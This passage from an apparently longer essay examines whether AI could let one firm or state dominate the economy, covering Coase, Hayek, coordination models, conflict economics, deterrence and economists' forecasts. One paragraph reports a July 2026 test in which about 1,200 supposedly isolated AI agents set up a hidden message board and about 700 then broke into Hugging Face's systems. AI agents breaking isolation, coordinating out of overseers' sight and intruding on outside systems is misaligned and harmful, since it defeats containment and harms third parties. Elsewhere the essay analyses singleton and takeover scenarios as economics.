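A company that wanted the income from both AI and the robots that use it would have to run farms, hospitals and building sites as well as data centres. Spreading the fixed cost of training AI over more work would favour such a company. But most economists expect a firm to become unwieldy long before it runs the whole economy.

### Why firms stop growing

Coase (1937) gave the standard explanation in *The Nature of the Firm*. He began by asking why firms exist if prices can direct production, and answered that using a market has a cost. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate a contract for each exchange, and guess what they will need. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

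Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. Organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows. The work becomes more varied and spread out, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the market or leaving it to another firm.

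Suppose any market transaction costs $10 to arrange, and the nth transaction a firm organises for itself costs n cents. The firm organises 1,000 transactions itself and uses the market for the rest. If AI halves the cost of organising, the firm grows to 2,000 transactions. If AI instead halves the cost of using the market, the firm shrinks to 500, and if it halves both, the firm stays the same size.

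Coase saw that the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, because it made it easier both to manage a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI agents could make firms smaller by finding prices, negotiating and enforcing agreements more cheaply. It predicts that companies will still keep some work in-house, especially work that depends on specialised records that are hard to move.

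Dispersed knowledge also limits how large an organisation can grow. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody can gather in one place all the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, and people often can't put what they know into words. Statistics omit these details, so Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to make the decisions.

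Hayek was arguing against socialist planning, but a firm that ran the whole economy would also be a central planner, with no outside prices to guide it. Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners can't work out the best use of machines and materials without a market in them. For example, a company that owned every steelworks and every factory that used steel would have no market price for steel. Some defenders of planning replied that managers of ordinary firms already solve the same problems. Coase thought they had a point, but noted that a firm in a competitive economy arises only where it organises production more efficiently than the market does.

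### Giant firms and giant AIs

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compared fears of a single dominant AI with a forecast by Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. They expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Hanson wrote that most scholars now reject the idea that firms would become huge without regulation.

He based this on research into whether companies should make or buy what they need. Making something in-house tends to be better when it has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. For example, an airline buys its coffee but plans its own timetable, because the timetable affects its crews, aircraft and prices.

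Hanson had already argued against a local takeoff on the grounds that innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. Here he asked whether tasks come in large lumps, a question raised by the engineer Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler pictured advanced AI as many services, often from separate firms. One might translate documents, another suggest ways to carry out a request, and another test new systems. Improving AI would itself be a service, so no system would need to improve itself. Each task would also be too narrow to give a system any reason to take over the world.

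The critics Hanson quoted expected unified systems to perform better than separate services. Rohin Shah pointed out that in vision and language, systems trained on a whole task had beaten those that engineers assembled from parts. He thought separate services would come first and a single general agent would later outperform them at most tasks. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that combining services that need similar abilities would be cheaper. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer. If people had to check every step that separate services proposed, the cure might arrive hours or months later than if one agent did everything, and the delay might tempt someone to use the single agent instead.

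The critics have been closer to the truth about the technology, since one model can now translate, write software and design proteins. But thousands of companies rent the same model, so a very general AI doesn't require a very large firm. A different weakness in Hanson's argument is that it relies on make-or-buy research about organisations made up of people, which is a poor guide to AI companies if AI removes the costs that kept those organisations small.

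### Moving local knowledge to the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation because it can record local knowledge and process far more of it than a person can. The paper's economic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. The three first decide who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds, and each receives a share based on how much they add, on average, to the groups the three could form. A manager who owns a café could keep running it if the bargaining failed, so they have more reason to make the effort.

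Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of the cafés raises the return on effort, and let α be the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, it is enough for coordination to raise the return on effort by more than 60 per cent.

Suppose that only the manager knows the neighbourhood, and that a café is worthless without this knowledge. Headquarters gains nothing by owning a café it can't run, while the manager loses the option of running it independently and makes less effort. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek thought. But if AI records what the manager knows, headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, and the formula applies again.

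Headquarters may still be unable to keep track of everything. If there are N similar cafés and it can handle the information from only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, above 2.4 if it can handle 50, and above 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers as AI improves.

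Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is good evidence about the direction of change but not its extent. They assume that coordination multiplies the return by the same factor, λ, whichever businesses a firm combines. Two cafés can share recipes and suppliers, but a café and a steelworks have little to coordinate, so λ should fall towards 1 as a firm spreads into unrelated industries. They acknowledge that AI may also make decentralisation possible where it wasn't before, by giving local managers knowledge that only headquarters used to have. They also accept that AI handles rare situations less well than common ones, and that some decisions can't wait for a message to reach the centre, but they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

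Retailing offers some precedents. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of the American market has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the American private sector, the equivalent measure has risen by only 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

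Even in retailing, the four leaders remain separate companies. Walmart also left its suppliers independent and gave them live sales data through a system called Retail Link. As with Coase's telephone, the technology that helped Walmart manage more stores also made it easier to buy from outside suppliers.

### Employees who are copies

Better information would not stop employees from hiding mistakes or departments from fighting over budgets. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI could remove most of these problems too. If every worker in a company were an AI loyal to the chief executive, the company would no longer need to monitor its staff or design incentives for them. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put one AGI in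 charge to outcompete countries that refused to.

Naudé relays a similar suggestion about companies with robot workers and robot investors. AI would remove the coordination costs and information problems that limit the size of human organisations, and one corporation might end up running the entire economy. Naudé calls such visions highly speculative. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh suggest more modestly in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that firms could enter many more industries if AI agents are cheap to coordinate and can apply what they learn in one industry to another.

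Loyal copies would settle conflicts below the chief executive, but shareholders, founders and directors could still disagree about what the company should do, and they would have more to fight over in a larger company. Dai's argument also doesn't show which company would win. If every company can staff itself with loyal copies, they all become easier to manage, and one absorbs the others only if it has some further advantage, such as much better AI.

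Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose that a hundred managers, judging independently, each have a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a new technology. About five of them will get it wrong, and their competitors can take their customers. If a hundred copies of one AI reason the same way, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the copies are wrong, no competitor is left to do better. A company could avoid this by using several different AIs, though it would then have to coordinate workers that think differently.

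### A threshold for coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at a task such as coding or writing, and coordination is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, has an output per worker of

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where L is the firm's competence, y is its workers' average ability to coordinate, and φ, set at 1.75, measures the gain from dividing up the work. If y is below 1, output per worker is highest when the firm's size is

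φ/(1 − y) − 1

| Ability to coordinate (y) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 workers |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for a firm's best size doesn't include its workers' competence. If they get better at coding, the firm produces more but has no reason to hire more of them.

More competent AI can even make firms smaller by changing the mix of people and AIs they employ. In a firm where half the workers are people with a y of 0.9 and half are AIs with a y of 0.7, the average y is 0.8 and the best size is about eight. If the AIs get so good at the work that the firm makes them nine-tenths of its workforce, the average falls to 0.72 and the best size to about five.

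Firms grow again once AI gets better at coordinating. When an AI's y passes 1, a larger firm of AIs always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and in a very large market nearly all production moves to a single firm. That firm's workforce may later shrink, because each AI produces more while demand is limited.

A very large firm's advantage could still be small. If y is 1.05, a firm with a million workers produces only about 40 per cent more per worker than a firm with a thousand. This would be enough to undercut competitors selling an identical product, but perhaps not to win customers who prefer something different. In the example, firms that employ people survive in a small niche market even when a single AI firm supplies the large market.

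The giant also earns no profit. Anyone can rent the same AI at the same price, so if the giant charged more than its costs, a newcomer could replace it. A firm could therefore become enormous without earning profits that it might turn into political power. This would change if one company owned the only AI that could coordinate so well and refused to rent it out. Imas and colleagues themselves expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single giant in practice.

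Today's AI seems to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord that put y for teams of AI agents between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce three to five times as much. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons to use a large team. In other tests from 2025, teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, often because they lost information when passing work on. The best models have improved a great deal since then.

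In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale on a project that nobody had given them, which casts doubt on the idea that AI workers will share their employer's aims. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and used it to set up a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages there, based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

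Staffing so far fits the early phase of this economic model, in which firms shrink. Imas and colleagues cite findings that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others of the same age and have fewer layers of management, and that software developers who use AI work in smaller groups. But staff numbers can be a misleading measure of a firm's size. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to earlier research in which companies that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales rather than staff. Imas and colleagues recommend counting a company's AI agents as well as its employees. By that measure, a start-up with ten employees and a thousand agents is already large.

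## From economic dominance to control

A company of any size keeps what it produces only if somebody protects its property. A monopoly becomes a singleton, an agency that can defeat every threat to its supremacy, only when nobody can tax, regulate, seize or attack it. Most economic models can't represent this step because they assume that owners keep what they own.

### Property rights as an assumption

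*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a long tradition of assuming that property rights are enforced perfectly and at no cost. The assumption is reasonable for studying the price of bread, since a baker can call the police if robbed, but it fails between states, which have no police to call. It also fits badly with the usual assumption that people pursue their own interests, because purely selfish people would use force whenever it gained them more than trade.

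The economics of conflict does not assume that property is secure. People in its models can make things, take things from others, or defend what they have. The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice in 1954, but few colleagues followed him until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman revived the subject around 1990.

### The contest function

These models need a rule for who wins. If two sides commit forces F₁ and F₂, the most common rule gives the first side a chance of winning equal to

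F₁^m/(F₁^m + F₂^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. The table shows the larger side's chance when the forces split 60 to 40.

| m | Chance that the larger side wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 98% |

Hirshleifer points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that the larger force becomes certain to win as m approaches infinity. The formula can also give each side's share of a divided prize.

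Better weapons increase a side's effective strength, while a higher m increases the stronger side's chance of winning. If AI made the smaller side's forces twice as effective, its 40 would count as 80, and it would win 57 per cent of the time at an m of 1 and 95 per cent at an m of 10. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, so these numbers only illustrate the argument.

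### When rivalry without a ruler lasts

Each side also chooses how much to spend on arms. In *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Caruso works through Hirshleifer's basic model, in which two sides divide their resources between production and arms, then split their combined output according to how much each spent on arms. If they have resources of 60 and 40, and m is 1, each spends 25 on arms. Together they produce 50 and get 25 each, although one started with 50% more resources than the other. The poorer side loses less by diverting resources from production, because most of the output it could seize is the other side's.

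Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It weakens as m rises. When m is 3, each side spends 37.5 on arms, and they still split equally the 25 they produce together. When m is 10, the poorer side spends all 40 of its resources on arms and the richer side spends about 44. The richer side then gets about 11.5 and the poorer 4.5, a more unequal split than they started with. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, likewise conclude that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

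In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when such a rivalry can last. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above, as when gold miners fight claim jumpers, elephant seals fight over mates, or states compete for the Earth's resources. He found that anarchy can be stable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, which requires a low m, and each side's income stays above what it needs to survive. If each side in the example needed an income of 15, both would survive at an m of 1, but neither would at an m of 3.

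When these conditions fail, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, in which one side dominates. It may also become what Hirshleifer called amorphy, in which nobody holds resources for long, as with fish in the open sea. A singleton would be a hierarchy covering the whole world.

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) puts the dividing line at an m of 1. In its model, rulers attack their neighbours and the winner takes all of the loser's resources. The higher m is, the more a resource advantage raises the chance of winning. A ruler with 60 units of resources who attacks one with 40 ends up with 77 on average if m is 3, but only 55 if m is 0.5. When m is above 1 and there are at least three kingdoms, at least one ruler always wants to keep fighting, and war ends only when one ruler has conquered everyone within reach.

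When m is below 1, peace can last if the kingdoms have similar resources. But the others all want to attack a ruler who is far richer than they are, so a large lead can be dangerous. Still, low decisiveness may not prevent domination. When Dziubiński and colleagues let rulers capture territory gradually, a single ruler eventually emerged whether m was above or below 1.

### What would make conflict over AI decisive

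The exponent m is high when luck has little effect on the outcome. Suppose the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning any single engagement. If one engagement settles everything, the weaker side has a 40 per cent chance of winning. If victory goes to the side that wins most of 101 independent engagements, the weaker side's chance falls to about 2 per cent, the same as when m is 10.

AI could therefore raise m by turning a conflict into many fast contests where quality counts each time. It could also remove some of the protections Hirshleifer noted for weaker sides, which keep something when they have refuges, when information is poor, or when the winner gets tired or distracted. AI systems don't tire, and they may make it harder to hide. A very fast contest would also end before the weaker side could copy what had beaten it.

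But the 98 per cent depends on the engagements being independent. Forces that all run copies of one model could fail together, in which case luck would matter again. Better AI could also help defenders more than attackers. Nobody knows which of these effects would be larger.

### Acting before the lead is complete

A follower that expects to be dominated has a reason to go to war early. Suppose it receives 40 of a world total of 100 this year, but expects only 10 a year after that. War now would permanently cut the total to 70 a year and give the follower a 40 per cent chance of winning all of it, worth 28 a year on average. The follower would get more from peace in the first year, 40 against 28, but over two years it would get more from war, 56 against 50, and the advantage of war grows after that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that caring about the future can make a country more willing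 to fight.

The leader could promise the follower 28 a year to keep the peace. But once the leader was dominant, it could break the promise, and no court could stop it.

Rivals could act early without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a strategic monopoly. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat alone might keep progress slow, but only while states can see and interfere with one another's projects. Frontier training now requires many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. The quality of unreleased models is harder to judge, so rivals might act too late or against a lead that doesn't exist.

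A follower could also respond by racing harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is 1 if the winner takes everything. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. A smaller W makes it easier for both to pause.

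*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that an intelligence explosion gives a country a decisive strategic advantage only if the country keeps control of its AI systems, which is less likely if it develops them quickly and carelessly.

### Nuclear deterrence

In Dziubiński's basic model, war transfers resources without destroying any, so the winner loses nothing. If war instead destroyed a fixed share of both sides' resources, the ruler with 60 would gain from attacking the one with 40 only if that share were below 22 per cent when m is 3, or 39 per cent when m is 10. A nuclear war could destroy far more than that. A follower with nuclear weapons can therefore deter an attack it could not defeat, provided enough of its weapons would survive to be used.

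Producing ten times as much as a nuclear-armed rival would not by itself protect the leader's cities. To rule that rival, the leader would have to remove its ability to retaliate or persuade it to submit. A rival can submit without a fight in a version of the contest function that depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that this version can produce peace, submission, insurgency or war, and that advances in weaponry cause conflict more often than they resolve it.

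Deterrence works less well against a rival that gets richer without attacking. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion, but it could hardly do so over lost export markets. So nuclear weapons might protect a country's independence while its share of world output shrank to almost nothing.

### Foreign suppliers

A leader that depends on foreign suppliers is open to pressure from them. The IMF (2026) describes an input as a choke point if a dominant country controls most of its supply to another economy and good alternatives are hard to find. The United States and its allies provide 80 to 90 per cent or more of financial services in many countries. But the United States itself depends on foreign suppliers for chips. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors,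 using machines that only ASML produces.

AI could become a choke point too. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion*, find that a country's power over others rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. To see why, suppose that losing a supplier with a share s of the market multiplies a buyer's costs by 1/(1 − s). A supplier with 95 per cent of the market could then threaten to raise a buyer's costs twentyfold, while one with 85 per cent could threaten to raise them less than sevenfold. Buyers can therefore protect themselves well by getting a modest amount elsewhere. Open-weight models already offer this protection, since a country that loses access to the best AI can still run models that are a few months older.

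In a newer version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues show that the dominant country can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries are then more willing to keep depending on it. In *The Great Game* (2026), the same economists model two dominant countries, each of which may limit sales to its rival and press the rest of the world to buy less from that rival.

### Coalitions of followers

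Followers may be much harder to defeat if they unite. Suppose a leader has resources of 40, six followers have 10 each, and m is 3. If the leader fights the followers one at a time and adds each loser's resources to its own, it has a 97 per cent chance of defeating all six. If the followers unite at the start, its chance is 23 per cent.

But they may not unite. Each would rather leave the effort to the others, and they would have to agree on how to divide what they won. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that if managing such quarrels takes any resources, a coalition of everyone is generally not the most efficient arrangement. The members of Davidson's bloc of countries that outgrows the rest may also turn on one another. A coalition also needs something to fight or bargain with. Carvalho therefore wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems, to preserve the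 balance of power.

### A company and its government

A company starts from a much weaker position than a country, because in the contest function a side with no forces cannot win, however rich it is. Carvalho points out that governments took control of factories during major wars, and that Henry Ford's car plants made bombers in the Second World War. He expects governments to get involved with AI companies even in peacetime, because AI has obvious military uses.

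But government involvement could strengthen the companies. In Carvalho's scenario, competition with China and a desperate need for economic growth lead the American government to exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps to finance them, limits competition between them and guards their models against theft. The leading companies and the security services end up in a partnership that he calls the AI complex. No company has to overpower the state, because the companies and the state come to want the same things.

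The partnership then spreads through the economy. Government backing lets AI companies borrow cheaply and buy their suppliers and customers. They can also exploit the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $4 million. Once the staff have gone, the AI company can raise its price to $10 million or more, since the firm would also have to pay to recruit and train new people. This works only if competitors don't offer a similar model for less.

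Wealth turns into political power in several ways. Companies can spend it on lobbying, donations and persuasion. As AI replaces workers, income tax revenue falls just when more people need welfare payments, so the government must rely on taxing the AI sector and bargain with it over what to fund. The sector could also deny its models to firms it disliked, or to whole countries, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

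Korinek and Vipra similarly warn that if AI could do all work, the market for AI models would be the entire economy, and concentration in that market would probably bring an "unprecedented accumulation of power". They don't model how this would happen, but Carvalho's steps supply a mechanism.

Carvalho stresses competition policy because most of these steps require market power. If several companies sell similar models, none of them can extort a customer or deny a country access. He wants regulators, who now focus on consumer welfare, to focus on preventing the accumulation of economic control. Korinek and Vipra also see competition policy as a way to limit political power as well as keep markets working. Carvalho thought the release of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in January 2025 had made the competitive outcome much more likely, though a few companies selling applications could still gain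 considerable influence.

One weakness of competition policy in Carvalho's scenario is that the government that would have to enforce it is itself restricting competition to stay ahead of China. He also describes a danger that doesn't depend on market concentration. Elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they needed workers and feared strikes and revolts. If machines did the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to share power, even if many AI companies were competing. To guard against this, he proposes political reforms such as choosing some legislators by lot.

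Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case, in which the United States and China still remain rivals. Companies and government could therefore merge and end democracy in one country without producing a singleton.

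## How economists have treated the subject

Few economists have followed the argument from a technical lead all the way to political control. The profession was also slow to take up the related idea of increasing returns, which economists knew about for most of a century before they made much use of it.

### Increasing returns

In the textbook theory of perfect competition, many small firms sell at a price that none of them can influence. Each expands until an extra unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The theory works only if that cost rises as the firm grows. If it keeps falling, the firm has no reason to stop expanding, and one seller can end up with the market.

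Alfred Marshall saw this problem in 1890, but he also thought that costs fell as many industries grew. He therefore stressed external economies, the savings that a growing industry offers to every firm, such as a large pool of skilled workers. Costs can then fall without any firm getting ahead of its rivals, much as spillovers let all AI developers advance together. But this explanation leaves out the savings that a firm makes by growing itself. Piero Sraffa pointed out in 1926 that theorists had dropped those savings because they didn't fit with competition. In 1939 John Hicks wrote that giving up perfect competition, as increasing returns seemed to require, threatened to wreck "the greater part of economic theory".

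Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalled that resistance to the idea of increasing returns was still strong when he was a student in the early 1970s. His teachers said that their results held if there was enough "convexity", meaning diminishing returns, but seemed unwilling to discuss what happened without it. At a lunch in Berkeley in 1987, one respected economist told him that increasing returns didn't exist. Another said that if they did, economists couldn't allow them, because every minor industry would ask for a handout. That worry may have been reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether costs fall with scale.

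By then Arthur had spent more than three years trying to publish his paper on how a market can lock in to one technology. The *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected it. The *American Economic Review* rejected it again under a new editor, and the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989 only after a second appeal. Arthur partly blamed his decision to write simply enough for undergraduates to follow. The mathematics was too easy to impress anyone technically, and the paper didn't solve a problem that economists already recognised.

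Paul Krugman, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on trade, thinks this story is a legend. His *An Increasing Returns Chronology* lists the models of competition under increasing returns that several theorists built between 1975 and 1978. He published his own trade model in 1979, and by 1982 the new trade theory had a name and a conference in Geneva. Paul Romer finished a dissertation on increasing returns and growth in 1983, the year Arthur wrote his paper. Collins's *The outsider to the narrow-minded profession* quotes Krugman as saying that the idea was neither new nor "obstinately opposed".

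The journals' record mostly supports Krugman. The *American Economic Review* published Katz and Shapiro's paper on network effects in 1985, so at least one journal that rejected Arthur was willing to publish work on the subject. Rejection is also common, even for leading economists. Gans and Shepherd surveyed more than 140 of them for *How Are the Mighty Fallen* (1994), and most of those who replied had had papers rejected, often many times.

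The kinds of increasing returns that economists adopted first mostly allowed many firms to survive. In the new trade theory, each firm's costs fall as it grows, but the firms sell slightly different products, so none takes the whole market. In Romer's theory, knowledge spills over from each firm to the others. Michael Spence came closer to winner-take-all in 1981, when he showed how learning could leave only a few firms in a high-technology market. Arthur's model had a single winner that nobody could predict, and he thought this unpredictability was the main obstacle to economists accepting it, because they wanted one definite answer.

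Economists eventually accepted Arthur's theory, and by the 1990s it had become standard for technology markets. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Eric Schmidt said that Sun Microsystems had launched the programming language Java because of it. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur's 1989 paper with over 13,000 citations. Economists who study digital platforms now routinely ask whether a market will tip toward a single firm, so economists' doubts about a singleton can't come from ignorance of winner-take-all markets.

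### Few papers on a singularity

Economists have written little about AI that might transform the whole economy or escape human control. Naudé collected three complaints about this by economists. Joshua Gans remarked in 2018 that economists had paid little attention to the problem of giving AI the right values. In 2020 Trammell and Korinek found that most economists who wrote about AI were concerned with jobs. They said that the risk of an AI catastrophe had received "little direct attention", as had the possibility of a singularity, in which AI moves the economy into a new regime of much faster growth. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus wrote in 2021 that macroeconomists had produced a lot about robots but "remarkably little" on a singularity.

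These three remarks are credible because they come from people who had looked for such work and were doing some themselves. But none of the remarks mentions a single firm or state dominating the rest, so they show neglect of the wider subject and only imply neglect of the singleton.

Naudé's November 2022 paper is one of the few by an economist with "singleton" in the title, which also mentions mythical agents and a dark forest. The mythical agent is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory. Naudé argues that AI researchers are trying to build one whenever they give a system a goal to maximise. The dark forest is a universe in which civilisations hide because any that reveals itself may be attacked, possibly by an alien AI. Naudé took some inspiration from two theorems about interstellar trade that Krugman proposed in 1978.

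He described a singularity and existential risk from AI as science fiction, partly because AI systems of this kind operate in "small worlds", narrow settings with a limited set of possible outcomes, where they can do little harm. This argument was more reassuring in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, than it is now that a single model can do so many kinds of work.

Naudé still wanted economists to study the subject, as philosophers had done even though it was science fiction. He suggested that they model a collapse of growth caused by AI, examine the physical limits of growth, and improve their methods for dealing with rare catastrophes. He also feared that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would discredit the subject with what he called "Pascalian fanaticism". The phrase refers to a thought experiment in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises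 to come back with $1 million if his victim hands over a wallet containing $10. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that he will keep his word, the promise has an expected value of $100, so a naive calculation favours handing over the wallet. Naudé thought that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could mislead people in the same way.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of economists' views on AI, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching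 their current cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave the rapid level a 14 per cent chance, the moderate level 47 per cent and the slow level 39 per cent.

The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. The table shows the forecasts for the same period if AI reaches the rapid level by 2030.

| Group | Median forecast of yearly growth | Typical range, from 10th to 90th percentile |
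|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Economists would raise their median forecast by only one percentage point even if they were certain of rapid AI progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights the related finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities explains just 5.2 per cent of the variation in the forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, by contrast, argued in 2025 that forecasters broadly agree on the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive.

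Karger and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of whether one country would outgrow the others, although the researchers didn't ask that question. If the United States starts with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent a year, the American share in 2050 would be about 27 per cent at the economists' rate and 36 per cent at the AI experts' rate. The United States would have to grow by about 7.8 per cent a year to pass half by then, which Davidson considers the threshold for outgrowing everyone else. That rate is just above the economists' range but within the AI experts'.

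The sample has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 per cent completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for their fame, such as Nobel laureates. About a third came from the group working on AI, so the economists surveyed may take AI more seriously than the profession does. In *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, Chivers (April 2026) relayed a report that economists who had doubted AI's effect on employment were starting to take the possibility of a large effect seriously.

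Two shorter polls came closer to the question of who will benefit. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* asked 94 economists how widely the gains from AI would spread. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* reports that 54 per cent expected large gains in many or nearly all of the G20 countries over the next decade. In the World Economic Forum's September survey of chief economists, 69 per cent expected Chinese language models to catch up fully with American ones within a year, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026). Both majorities expected AI to spread, but the chief economists may be wrong about China, since some measures put Chinese developers further behind by November.

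AI researchers have mostly answered a different question from the economists. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers implied an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. This can't be compared directly with the economists' 14 per cent for 2030, but Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and economists the same question. The experts put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 62 per cent, and the economists put it at 61 per cent.

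### From 0.07 to 30 per cent

Published growth forecasts vary far more than the medians in the survey. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) compares such estimates with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by as much as 18 per cent a year. Aschenbrenner suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent or more by the end of the decade, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this as its scenario for an intelligence explosion.

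The table converts each figure into the size of the American economy after ten years, assuming that it would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year and that extra productivity adds equally to output.

| Source of the figure | Growth | Output after ten years, compared with the 2 per cent path |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points extra | 0.7% larger |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points extra | 5 to 14% larger |
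| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points extra | 16% larger |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 18% a year | 4 times as large |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year | 11 times as large |

Acemoglu's figure is what he considers realistic for the next ten years, whereas Korinek's 18 per cent is what would follow from one set of assumptions about AI, not necessarily what he expects. Slow growth also wouldn't rule out every singleton scenario. Yudkowsky has said he expects growth of about 5 per cent a year to continue until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case there would be no warning in the growth figures.

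### How the forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026,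 though formal validation could take several years.

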